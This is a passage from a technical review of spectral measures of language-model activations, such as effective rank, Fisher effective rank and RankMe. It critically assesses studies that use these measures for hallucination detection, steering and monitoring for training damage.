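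The disagreement with EigenTrack is harder to explain in this way, because its leading-eigenvalue sum also depends on the size of the cloud of vectors and was larger for hallucinated text. But EigenTrack doesn't centre its vectors, so the sum includes the length of the average vector as well as the spread around it. The two studies also used different tasks and different definitions of a wrong answer, and longer or more varied answers could affect either score. Computing mean distance, total variance and effective rank for the same answers would show whether the size and shape of the cloud change in opposite directions.

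## Fisher effective rank and the view that only directions affecting the output matter

The measures described so far count every direction in which activations vary, whether or not it affects the next-token probabilities. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the next-token probabilities depend only on the first. If both coordinates have a variance of 1, the effective rank is 2. If the variance of the second falls to 0.01, the effective rank falls to 1.06, although the model's predictions stay the same.

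Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, point out that a direction can have a large variance because of frequent but unimportant variation, while a direction with a small variance can strongly influence the prediction. In earlier interpretability research, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) had already acted on this concern by dropping directions that explain variance in one layer but have no influence on later layers.

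Fisher effective rank addresses the objection by counting the directions to which the output responds, instead of those in which the activations vary.

### The Fisher matrix of a hidden activation

The Fisher matrix describes how the next-token probabilities respond when one token's hidden activation $h$ moves slightly and the other tokens' activations at that layer stay fixed. For each possible next token $y$, let $g_y = \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)$ be the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients, weighted by the token probabilities:

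$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid h)\, g_y g_y^\top .$$

Its link to the output uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If a small change $\delta$ in the activation turns $p$ into $p'$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\, \delta .$$

This follows from expanding $\log p(y \mid h+\delta)$ to second order. The first-order terms average to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. For the same reason, the average matrix of second derivatives is $-F$, which leaves the expression above.

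*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 small changes at different depths, the measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000.

The matrix has a simple form at the last layer. Each token $y$ has an output vector $w_y$, and its score before conversion to a probability (its logit) is the dot product of $w_y$ with $h$. Ignoring the final normalisation step, $g_y = w_y - \bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. The Fisher matrix is therefore the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction. For an earlier layer,

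$$F_{\text{earlier}} = J^\top F_{\text{last}}\, J ,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the last-layer activation with respect to the earlier one.

Fisher effective rank is the effective rank of this matrix, computed from its eigenvalues. It depends only on their relative sizes, not on their sum. That sum, the trace, measures how sensitive the output is overall. A small random change with variance $s^2$ in every direction produces an average KL divergence of about $\frac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses the Fisher matrix to trace predictions back to input tokens, calls the trace "total information".

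The better-known Fisher matrix uses gradients with respect to a model's weights, so it describes how the output would respond to further training. For Llama-3-8B it would have about 8 billion rows, while the Fisher matrix for a hidden activation has 4,096. Both matrices have the same mathematical structure. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the activation version is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a measure of curvature that optimisation researchers normally compute over weights.

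Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the distance between two labelled groups with the spread inside each group. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) apply it to the hidden activations of factual and hallucinated answers. If factual answers average 0 along some axis and hallucinated ones average 4, both with a variance of 1, the usual formula gives $4^2/(1+1) = 8$. The ratio needs labels and doesn't measure how the output responds to changes along that axis.

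### A worked example at the last layer

If all output vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the Fisher matrix in the coordinates they define is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which depends only on the token probabilities.

With $k$ equally likely tokens, this matrix has $k-1$ eigenvalues of $1/k$ and one of zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising all $k$ logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Fisher effective rank is therefore $k-1$. For three tokens, the rank is 2 and the trace is 0.667.

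If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.0294 and 0.01, with shares of 75% and 25%, and the effective rank is about 1.76. The effective rank has changed little, although the model has gone from equal probabilities to near certainty. The trace has fallen to 0.039, a seventeenth of its earlier value.

The effective rank would stay above 1 even if the model were more certain. If the two unlikely tokens each have probability $\varepsilon$, the eigenvalues are $3\varepsilon(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, their shares approach 75% and 25%, and the effective rank approaches 1.75. With more unlikely tokens, a nearly certain prediction can have a much higher effective rank than an uncertain one, as the last row of this table shows.

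| Next-token probabilities | Fisher effective rank | Trace | Damped count, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Three of 1/3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.94 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.039 | 1.25 |
| 0.9999 and a hundred of 0.000001 | 19 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The Fisher effective rank has to be read together with the trace. The rank gives the number of directions over which the output's sensitivity is spread, and the trace gives the total sensitivity. When the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the rank is the lowest possible, even though the output is as uncertain as a choice between two tokens can be.

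The last column combines both kinds of information in a damped count that Picozzi uses, where the $\varphi_i$ are the Fisher eigenvalues:

$$N(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi_i + \alpha} .$$

An eigenvalue far above $\alpha$ adds almost 1 to the damped count, and one far below it adds almost nothing. The count is lowest for the nearly certain model, but it depends on the choice of $\alpha$.

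In real models, output vectors are not perpendicular, so the Fisher matrix could in principle contain information that the token probabilities do not. Picozzi compared predictions of the damped count from the probabilities alone with predictions that also used standardised output vectors, in 14 models from seven families. The probabilities alone gave the better prediction in every family. This suggests that a last-layer Fisher count mostly restates how concentrated the token probabilities are, which a user can measure with far less computation. The count would also miss a false answer given with high confidence, since the probabilities could be the same as for a true one.

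### Measured Fisher ranks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured Fisher effective rank while developing a method for steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They wanted to change one feature of the next word, such as verb tense, while affecting other predictions as little as possible. They computed the exact Fisher matrix for 100 contexts at each of four layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 numbers per activation.

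| Layer | Median Fisher effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Middle half of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 14.0 to 25.4 |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 20.7 to 41.7 |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 39.3 to 151.5 |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 51.7 to 154.3 |

The output therefore responds mainly to a small part of the activation space, which supports the objection's premise. The participation ratio of the same matrices was even lower, between about 6 and 34. That gap is typical of a spectrum with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail.

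The rank is lower at earlier layers because every later layer stretches some directions more than others, and these effects multiply. Suppose the last-layer Fisher matrix has two eigenvalues of 1, for an effective rank of 2. If the layer before it doubles the first coordinate, the eigenvalues at that layer's input are 4 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.65. A second such layer gives eigenvalues of 16 and 1, and an effective rank of 1.25. All three matrices describe the same prediction, so a low Fisher rank at an early layer doesn't mean that the prediction is spread over fewer next tokens.

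Fisher effective ranks were much smaller for larger models. The medians were between 4.3 and 5.6 at three layers of Llama-3-8B and between 3.2 and 6.1 at three layers of Qwen3-8B, or about 0.1% of 4,096 dimensions. Exact values would have taken too much computation for these models, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only 50 leading directions. This caps the effective rank at 50 and leaves out the contribution of the remaining directions. If 10% of the trace were spread evenly over 1,000 discarded directions, a measured rank of 4.25 would become about 10. The 8B figures are therefore hard to compare with those for GPT-2.

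The steering results give some evidence that the Fisher matrix describes real effects. Replacing the matrix with the identity, which counts every direction equally, typically made the side effects on other words 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers; the Fisher matrix's advantage was not significant at the deepest layers tested. The study did not compare Fisher effective rank between right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether the measure predicts errors.

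A second experiment shows that directions with high local sensitivity are not necessarily important. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) used gradients of the prediction loss to estimate the 128 most sensitive directions at the middle layer of ten models. Removing those directions from Mistral-7B's activation changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.06. Keeping only those directions changed the outputs of Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models by a KL divergence of 5 to 10. In GPT-2 models, removing the sensitive directions changed the output somewhat more than keeping only those directions.

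The result is possible because the Fisher matrix describes the effect of small changes, and deleting part of an activation is a large change. An activation may have only a small component along a very sensitive direction, so removing that component does little. It may also have large components along many less sensitive directions that the later layers depend on. Unreliable estimates could also partly explain the result for the largest models, where different halves of the 200 calibration texts gave different sets of directions. But TinyLlama and Phi-2 showed the same result with 2,000 texts.

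### Uncertainty in directions of low output sensitivity

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that hallucinations arise when a model detects that a question has no answer but still answers it, because that information lies in directions with little effect on the output. In their account, uncertain questions produce activations that spread over more directions, but the spread is "functionally silent" because the output hardly responds to those directions.

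They tested language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with an image generator and training checkpoints of two open models, Pythia and OLMo. The language models read three sets of questions:

- 500 easy factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Greece?", which the models answered with over 85% accuracy
- 2,000 impossible questions, which either had a false premise, such as "What was Genghis Khan's email address?", or lacked context, such as "How much does it cost?"
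- a "hallucination" set of misleading questions and questions about obscure facts, with 20% to 30% accuracy

For each set, Ruscio and Thompson built a matrix from the last token's activation for every question and computed its effective rank. They did not compute the participation ratio or Fisher effective rank. Their Fisher measure covers only one direction, described below.

| Model | Factual | Hallucination set | Impossible |
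|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 320 | 619 | 664 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 266 | 507 | 554 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 279 | 580 | 637 |

(The original table labels these values "entropy", but the entropy could not exceed about 8.5 in models of this size, so they must be its exponential.)

Effective rank is about twice as high for the uncertain questions, but the number of questions could explain this. A matrix's effective rank can't exceed the number of vectors in it, so 2,000 vectors can reach a much higher value than 500. Even for random noise in 4,096 dimensions, 2,000 vectors have more than three times the effective rank of 500. Ruscio and Thompson describe using all the questions in each set, so the comparison needs to be repeated with equal numbers of questions. The factual questions also follow a few templates, such as "Who wrote Dracula?", which would tend to keep their activations close together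 whether or not the model could answer them.

Another of the paper's measures, local intrinsic dimension, depends less on the number of questions. It uses the distances from each point to its 20 or so nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the points occupy locally. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for the hallucination set and 18.1 for impossible questions. Across seven language models, the averages for uncertain questions were 1.2 to 1.6 times those for factual questions, although the paper describes the difference as two- to threefold. In OLMo, the gap between the factual and hallucination sets grew from 2.3 after 1,000 training steps to 7.2 after 100,000. The questions were the same at both points, so the growth must come from something the model learned, but the model could have learned to separate the sets by topic and style as well as by answerability.

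Ruscio and Thompson measure how the output responds to movement along a "boundary vector", $b$, which is the average activation for uncertain questions minus the average for factual ones, scaled to length one. They move each activation 0.001 along $b$ and divide the resulting symmetrised KL divergence by the squared distance. This estimates $b^\top F b$, the Fisher sensitivity in that direction. In a late layer of Llama-3.2, the sensitivity was only about 0.005, although the two averages were 21.5 apart.

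However, their own control shows that the output is about as sensitive to the boundary vector as to a random direction. In late layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the sensitivities were 5.85 for the boundary vector and 5.98 for a random direction. For Qwen-2.5-3B, they were 20.76 and 19.89. If the output responds to only a few directions, as in the *FishBack* measurements, nearly any other direction will have little effect. The control therefore fits a weaker claim, that models have not learned to make their output especially sensitive to this signal. With larger steps, the boundary vector had more effect than a random direction. In late layers of Llama-3.2-3B, it changed the most likely next token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for a random direction.

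The small step may also make the sensitivity figures unreliable. Ruscio and Thompson say they chose it to suit 16-bit arithmetic. An activation in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 coordinates and an average length of about 17, so a typical coordinate is around 0.3. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.00024 apart at that size, but the step changes a typical coordinate by only 0.00002. If the program stores activations as 16-bit numbers, most coordinates would round back to their old values, and the measurement would mainly reflect which coordinates changed.

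The paper also claims that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, causes sensitivity to collapse. But its averages are higher after tuning. For impossible questions, sensitivity was 0.073 in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.547 in the instruction-tuned version. These averages could hide a fall confined to the last layers, but they don't support a general collapse.

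### Connecting the signal to the output

Ruscio and Thompson then used a linear probe to bypass the model's own mapping from activations to output. They trained the probe on middle-layer activations to distinguish factual from uncertain questions. For questions from the hallucination set, they increased the logit of a word such as "unsure" in proportion to the probe's estimate that the question was uncertain. Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0% to 99.75% in Qwen-2.5-3B.

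This shows that the activations contain enough information to trigger a refusal. It doesn't show that the information lay in directions that barely affect the output, because the bypass would work wherever a probe could read the information. A large enough bonus also guarantees a refusal whenever the probe gives a high estimate. There is no figure for how often the same bypass refuses easy factual questions, and a probe that classified every question as uncertain would also reach 100%. Because models get 20% to 30% of the hallucination set right, refusing all of it also loses correct answers.

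Ruscio and Thompson also tested the extra directions more directly, by moving uncertain activations towards the subspace that held 95% of the variance for factual questions. The share of answers that fell into repetitive loops rose from 9.9% to 12.9% in Llama and stayed at 1.8% in Qwen. If the extra spread were just noise around a sound representation, this intervention should have helped.

Independent work supports part of the account, namely that activations can hold information about answerability that ordinary output confidence lacks. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in five models. On SelfAware, a benchmark that draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, probes on hidden activations had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for output confidence. But a classifier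 that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87, so much of the information the probes appeared to detect was available from the wording.

Wagner also used CREPE, a set of real questions from one internet forum, some of which rest on a false premise. Predictions from wording alone scored 0.59, those from hidden activations 0.69 to 0.73, and those from output confidence 0.50 to 0.58. Hidden activations still did best, but they fell far short of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware. The impossible questions used by Ruscio and Thompson also differ from the factual ones in style, so their probe may have benefited from wording too.

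The signal could also reach the output in ways other than through output confidence. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest logit among words that begin an answer with the highest among words that begin an admission of ignorance. Across ten instruction-tuned models and three benchmarks, the difference between these logits separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

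So in those models the signal does reach the output but is often too weak to prevent an answer. The bypass experiment used base models, which lack the later training that teaches models to decline questions. Their 0% refusal rate may be due more to that missing training than to where uncertainty lies in the activations.

### Changing the coordinates

Effective rank and Fisher effective rank share a deeper problem, which is that a model's behaviour doesn't determine either of them. Suppose an engineer multiplies every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and changes the next step of the computation so that it first multiplies by $A^{-1}$. The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so every prediction stays the same. But the covariance $C$ and the Fisher matrix $F$ become

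$$C' = A\,C A^\top, \qquad F' = A^{-\top} F A^{-1} .$$

For example, let $C$ have eigenvalues 4 and 1 along the two coordinate axes, and let both eigenvalues of $F$ be 1. Halving the first coordinate gives the following results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $C$ | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Effective rank of the activations | 1.65 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues of $F$ | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Fisher effective rank | 2 | 1.65 |
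| Eigenvalues of $FC$ | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

The activations now look rounder and the output looks more selective, but the model behaves exactly as it did. The eigenvalues of the product $FC$ stay fixed for any invertible $A$, because

$$F'C' = A^{-\top} F A^{-1} A\, C A^\top = A^{-\top}(FC)\,A^\top .$$

The right-hand side is $FC$ written in different coordinates, so it has the same eigenvalues. These are also the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $C^{1/2} F C^{1/2}$, so they are real and non-negative, and researchers could compute an effective rank from them in the usual way. An eigenvalue is large only when the activations vary along a direction and the output responds to it. For small random changes with covariance $C$, half the sum of the eigenvalues equals, to second order, the average KL divergence they cause.

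The order of the matrices matters. The eigenvalues of $F^{-1}C$, which measure variation relative to sensitivity, change from 4 and 1 to 0.25 and 1 in the example. Bell uses a ratio of this kind to find directions in which prompts differ a lot but the output changes little. One direction in Mistral-7B had a ratio 148 times the average, but that figure holds only in the model's original coordinates.

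Whitening rescales the activations so that their covariance is the identity. The Fisher matrix in the new coordinates then has the same eigenvalues as $FC$. Bushnaq and colleagues whiten activations before looking for influential directions, although they measure influence on the next layer instead of the output. Their earlier method, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), describes the network in a way that does not change under invertible linear changes of coordinates.

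Making every activation ten times longer does not change either effective rank, but it divides the trace of $F$ by 100. This matters for the claim that sensitivity collapses in late layers. In Pythia, Ruscio and Thompson found that the average length of an activation grew from about 1.3 at the first layer to 20 at layer 30. If only scale had changed, sensitivity to a step of fixed length would have fallen by a factor of more than 200. A fair comparison between layers would use steps proportional to the spread of the activations, or the trace of $FC$.

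An arbitrary $A$ may not fit inside a standard transformer, because the normalisation steps depend on the coordinate system. But separately trained models do develop different activation geometries for similar behaviour. Picozzi gave ten models the same texts and compared how the models ranked pairs of texts by distance. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 when distances were computed from next-token probabilities, and 0.62 when they were computed from middle-layer activations.

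Comparing effective rank between a Llama and a Qwen model is risky, even at the same relative depth, because their activations use different coordinates. Comparing two answers from one fixed model avoids this problem. Comparing a model before and after further training carries some of this risk, since training can change the coordinates as well as the behaviour.

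## Whether damage lowers or raises the rank

Researchers who monitor training usually treat a fall in effective rank as the warning sign. The idea comes from image models, where a common failure confines the activations to a few directions. Language models go through a similar collapse at the very start of training. But after that, their effective rank can fall while they improve and rise while they get worse.

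### Collapse in image models

Self-supervised image models learn from unlabelled pictures. A typical method crops or recolours a picture to make two versions, and trains the network to give both similar vectors. The network could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same vector, but the result would be useless, so each method has some way of keeping the vectors apart. Even so, the vectors often vary along far fewer directions than they could, which researchers call dimensional collapse.

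The training loss is a poor guide to the quality of such a model, and the usual check, training a classifier on its vectors, needs labels. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective rank as a check that needs no labels. The proposal is based on a theorem by Thomas Cover, which implies that a linear classifier can fit its training labels better when its inputs have a higher rank. For example, if all vectors lie along a line, with cats first, then dogs, then horses, no single cut separates the dogs from both other groups, but a second direction could make that possible.

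The RankMe paper tested its rank measure on 110 models trained with five methods, using 11 datasets. Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe generally classified images better, including images from datasets they had not trained on. Choosing training settings by RankMe gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing them with labels.

Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car pictures, the best model trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank, and some degenerate models reached full rank. They also advise against comparing models trained with different methods, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance.

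Research on continual learning also links low rank with loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. Wang cites three studies, published between 2021 and 2024, in which rank fell along with plasticity.

### Collapse, expansion and compression in pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and built a matrix from the final-layer vector of each text's last token. They call their measure RankMe but compute it from covariance eigenvalues.

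Effective rank fell quickly at first, while the learning rate was still ramping up. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B continued one opening sentence with little but the word "dark", which Li and colleagues attribute to this collapse in rank. This is the best evidence that collapse accompanies bad output in language models. But a model that has barely started training would write poorly anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the collapse caused the repetition.

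The rank then grew two- to threefold, and during this expansion the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data more closely. In the third phase the rank fell again, and most of the improvement on the TriviaQA questions came during this compression. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout. The phases came in a similar order across model sizes and layers, although OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

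After the initial collapse, the rank often fell as the models improved. In all six models tested, RankMe correlated negatively across checkpoints with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions (−0.62 to −0.89).

These correlations are weaker evidence than their tiny p-values suggest. Judging by the size of the p-values, there were about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model, but successive checkpoints of one model are not independent. SciQ accuracy also rose during both expansion and compression, so the sign of the overall correlation depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Because accuracy rose throughout, anything that falls during training would correlate negatively with it.

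To explain the phases, Li and colleagues used a small linear model in which, as in real language models, some tokens are much more common than others and the vectors have fewer coordinates than there are tokens. The model first learned to separate the common tokens, which increased the rank. It then had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use, and the rank fell. This compression disappeared when they made all tokens equally common or gave the vectors enough coordinates.

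The accompanying theorem explains less than the simulation does. It shows that each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size, which doesn't by itself lower effective rank. If singular values of 4 and 2 both grow by half, they become 6 and 3, and their shares of the total stay the same. Effective rank falls only if the largest value grows by a larger percentage than the others.

The weaker directions can still matter after compression. Removing the ten strongest directions from the final OLMo-2-7B model lowered its SciQ accuracy only from 0.970 to 0.966. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

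### Ordinary training after pretraining

Later stages of training move the rank in both directions as well. Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, through three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, raised the rank.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour one answer over another, also raised the rank.
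- Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered it.

After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts per problem. It solved fewer than before when given 256 attempts, apparently because its answers had become less varied.

Li and colleagues suspect that the rise in rank during supervised fine-tuning comes from memorising the examples, and that this memorising makes the model somewhat worse on other kinds of input. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining. Later checkpoints had a higher rank before fine-tuning and fitted the fine-tuning data better. But their win rate against models fine-tuned on a dataset closer to the test fell from 14% to 9%. Later checkpoints had also been trained for longer, so the experiment can't separate that effect from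 the effect of a higher rank.

An alarm that responded to any large change in rank would therefore go off during normal training, whichever direction it watched.

### Comparing finished models

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, compared eight finished models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They ran the same 100 instruction texts through each model, truncated to lengths from 20 to 150 tokens, and pooled the last layer's token vectors at each length. They computed effective rank and participation ratio from the covariance eigenvalues, divided each by its maximum possible value, and kept the highest result across lengths.

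Both measures correlated negatively with scores on three benchmarks, which tested knowledge, difficult reasoning and instruction following. None of the six correlations was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only eight models.

The correlations were stronger on a task the researchers designed, in which a model continues a pattern such as DYDYDY. Scores correlated at −0.79 with participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank, and the relationship remained after they controlled for model size. On an existing task about closing brackets in the right order, the rank correlation with effective rank was −0.69, just short of statistical significance, and weakened to −0.55 with the same control.

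The pattern task's scoring limits what the result can show, because it counts matching symbols regardless of their order. If the correct continuation is DYD and a model writes YDY, it scores 0.67 even though every symbol is in the wrong place. Chakraborty and colleagues list starting a pattern at the wrong point as a typical error, so the score gives substantial credit for a common kind of failure.

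Dividing by the maximum also affects the comparison. An effective rank of 100 becomes 0.1 in a model with 1,000 coordinates per vector and 0.02 in a model with 5,000. Larger models usually have longer vectors and better scores, so dividing can produce a negative correlation even if every model uses the same number of directions. Controlling for parameter count removes only some of this effect, because models with the same parameter count can have different vector lengths.

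The order of the models also depends on how the researchers summarise the lengths. Using the median or mean gave nearly the same ranking as the maximum, but using the minimum gave an ordering by effective rank that correlated at −0.31 with the original.

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a sudden spike in effective rank or participation ratio could be a warning sign of unusual inputs or declining performance in a deployed model. They did not test this, and a difference between finished models doesn't show how any one of them would change as it deteriorated.

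### Damaging a model on purpose

Wang tested more directly whether damage lowers or raises the rank, by damaging the same model in different ways. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, and measured the last layer's activations on the same held-out texts throughout. In the first experiment, he ran each kind of training for 1,000 steps with three random seeds.

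Training repeatedly on eight examples did the most harm. The final held-out loss was 4.43, compared with 2.53 in the healthy runs, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 8% to about 1.2%. Yet effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues was 329, compared with 175 in the healthy runs, and centred RankMe was 878, compared with 813. Both measures were higher than in the healthy runs for all three seeds, and both differences were more than ten times the variation between seeds. A monitor that treats high rank as healthy would therefore have given this model the best rating.

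The rank rose because variance moved out of the leading direction. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 during training while the total rose from 650 to 820, so the leading direction's share dropped from 13.1% to 9.1%. Because Wang scaled all token vectors to the same length, the larger total means they pointed in more varied directions. Their average cosine similarity fell from about 0.37 to 0.20.

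Wang does not explain why repetition has this effect. Memorisation is a plausible cause, since Li and colleagues use it to explain why rank rises in supervised fine-tuning. But in Wang's experiment, healthy fine-tuning lowered effective rank from 192 in the original model to 175. The two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues measured only last tokens, so the results don't directly conflict, but they do show that supervised fine-tuning does not always raise rank.

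Setting the learning rate 15 times too high, with no gradual start, raised the loss to 3.15 and lowered centred RankMe. Effective rank computed from eigenvalues was 183, below the original model's 192. It was slightly above the healthy run's 175, but that difference was within the variation between seeds. The rank can therefore appear to rise or fall depending on whether a monitor compares the model with a healthy run or with its starting point.

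Rank can change clearly without damage. When Wang trained the model on one type of question, the loss was 2% worse than in healthy training. Centred RankMe still rose by about four times the variation between seeds, because that variation was very small.

### Damage from a shared starting point

In a second experiment, Wang gave the model 300 steps of healthy training, then continued from that checkpoint in four different ways for 600 steps each. The only new one was training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at eight times the normal learning rate. The ranges below cover three seeds.

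| Training after the shared start | Loss on Dolly | Loss on GSM8K | Change in centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 to 2.55 | 1.38 to 1.39 | −0.9 to −0.2 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.14 to 3.33 | 2.22 to 2.30 | −16.4 to −4.7 |
| Eight repeated examples | 3.95 to 4.60 | 2.42 to 3.00 | +64.6 to +74.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 2.97 to 2.99 | 1.09 to 1.11 | +3.3 to +3.8 |

Repetition and a high learning rate again moved centred RankMe in opposite directions. With a high learning rate, uncentred RankMe rose for two of the three seeds. The mathematics training made the model better at mathematics and worse at general instructions, so whether it counts as damage depends on what the model is for, which effective rank can't show.

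### A case where the worse failure has the higher rank

Effective rank also moved in both directions in the web-browsing agents that Gan and colleagues studied. The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a text-and-image model, that had already learned to complete tasks on web pages through supervised training. They then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. The table shows effective rank at layer 35, near the end of the network. The last column shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version kept the same most likely next token.

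| Learning rate | Success, 4B | Effective rank, 4B | Effective rank, 8B | Same top token, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49% | 9.2 | 13.6 | – |
| 0.000003 | 53% | 10.1 | 15.1 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 33% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0.00002 | 0% | 13.9 | 19.6 | 0% |

In the smaller model, the middle learning rate partly damaged the agent and made its rank collapse. The highest rate destroyed the agent, but its rank ended higher than it started. An alarm for falling rank would therefore detect the partial damage but not the complete failure.

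In the larger model, the middle rate produced a similar collapse in rank, but the top prediction changed in only 5% of cases. This may have happened because a single direction grew very large without much effect on the output. Such growth alone can bring the eigenvalue version of effective rank close to one.

To find the cause of the partial damage, Gan and colleagues also restored the original weights of one part of the 4B network at a time and retested the network on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Restoring either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights, the two main parts of each layer, raised the success rate from 11% to 37% or more. When they restored random sets of weights instead, the success rate averaged only 19%. This locates the damage, but it doesn't show that the low rank caused the failure, because restoring weights changes much more than the rank.

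Effective rank was also a poor sign of improvement. On tasks where reinforcement learning helped, success rose from 20% to 42%, while effective rank rose only from 6.9 to 7.1. Most of these rank measurements come from one or a few checkpoints per condition.

### A monitor for changes in both directions

A monitor can raise an alarm when the rank moves too far in either direction. Wang built one from five measures: centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions holding 95% of the variance, a score based on the log-determinant, and the average cosine similarity between token vectors. He computed them every ten steps and ran separate tests for a rise and a fall in each, for ten tests in total.

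Each test adds up evidence over time, so that a small but persistent change can trigger it. For a rise, the running score is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is how far the current reading lies above the healthy average, in standard deviations. Three readings in a row at 2 standard deviations take the score from 0 to 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The alarm sounds when any of the ten scores passes its threshold.

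Wang set the averages and thresholds using healthy runs from two seeds and tested the monitor on the third, then rotated the seeds. Three types of training to detect and three test seeds gave nine cases. For comparison, he set a second alarm to go off when the held-out loss rose three standard deviations above its healthy average.

| Training to detect | Steps until spectral alarm | Steps until loss alarm | Spectral alarm's lead in each case, in steps |
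|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10 to 20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Mathematics problems | 20 to 60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |

The spectral monitor detected every case within 60 steps. An alarm triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe missed the repeated examples with all three seeds. But the spectral monitor fired before the loss alarm in only one of the nine cases, by a single reading. It tied in two and fired later in the other six.

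The loss is a hard baseline for the spectral monitor to beat because it varies little between healthy runs on the same texts, so even a small increase is noticeable. In the mathematics runs, the monitor raised an alarm before the loss had risen 0.30 above the healthy level, which took 190 to 220 steps. The monitor can therefore warn before the damage becomes large, but the loss alarm warns sooner. Like the monitor, the loss needs no labels, since the next token in a text serves as the correct answer, and the model can compute the loss in the same pass that produces the hidden activations.

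The spectral monitor also raised a false alarm on every healthy test run, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss alarm raised none. Healthy runs differ slightly, and when a test accumulates evidence, a small constant difference eventually triggers an alarm. Centred RankMe was about 814.2 in one healthy run and 813.0 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This gap of 2.4 standard deviations adds 1.9 to the score at every reading, so the score passes a threshold of 12 within seven readings.

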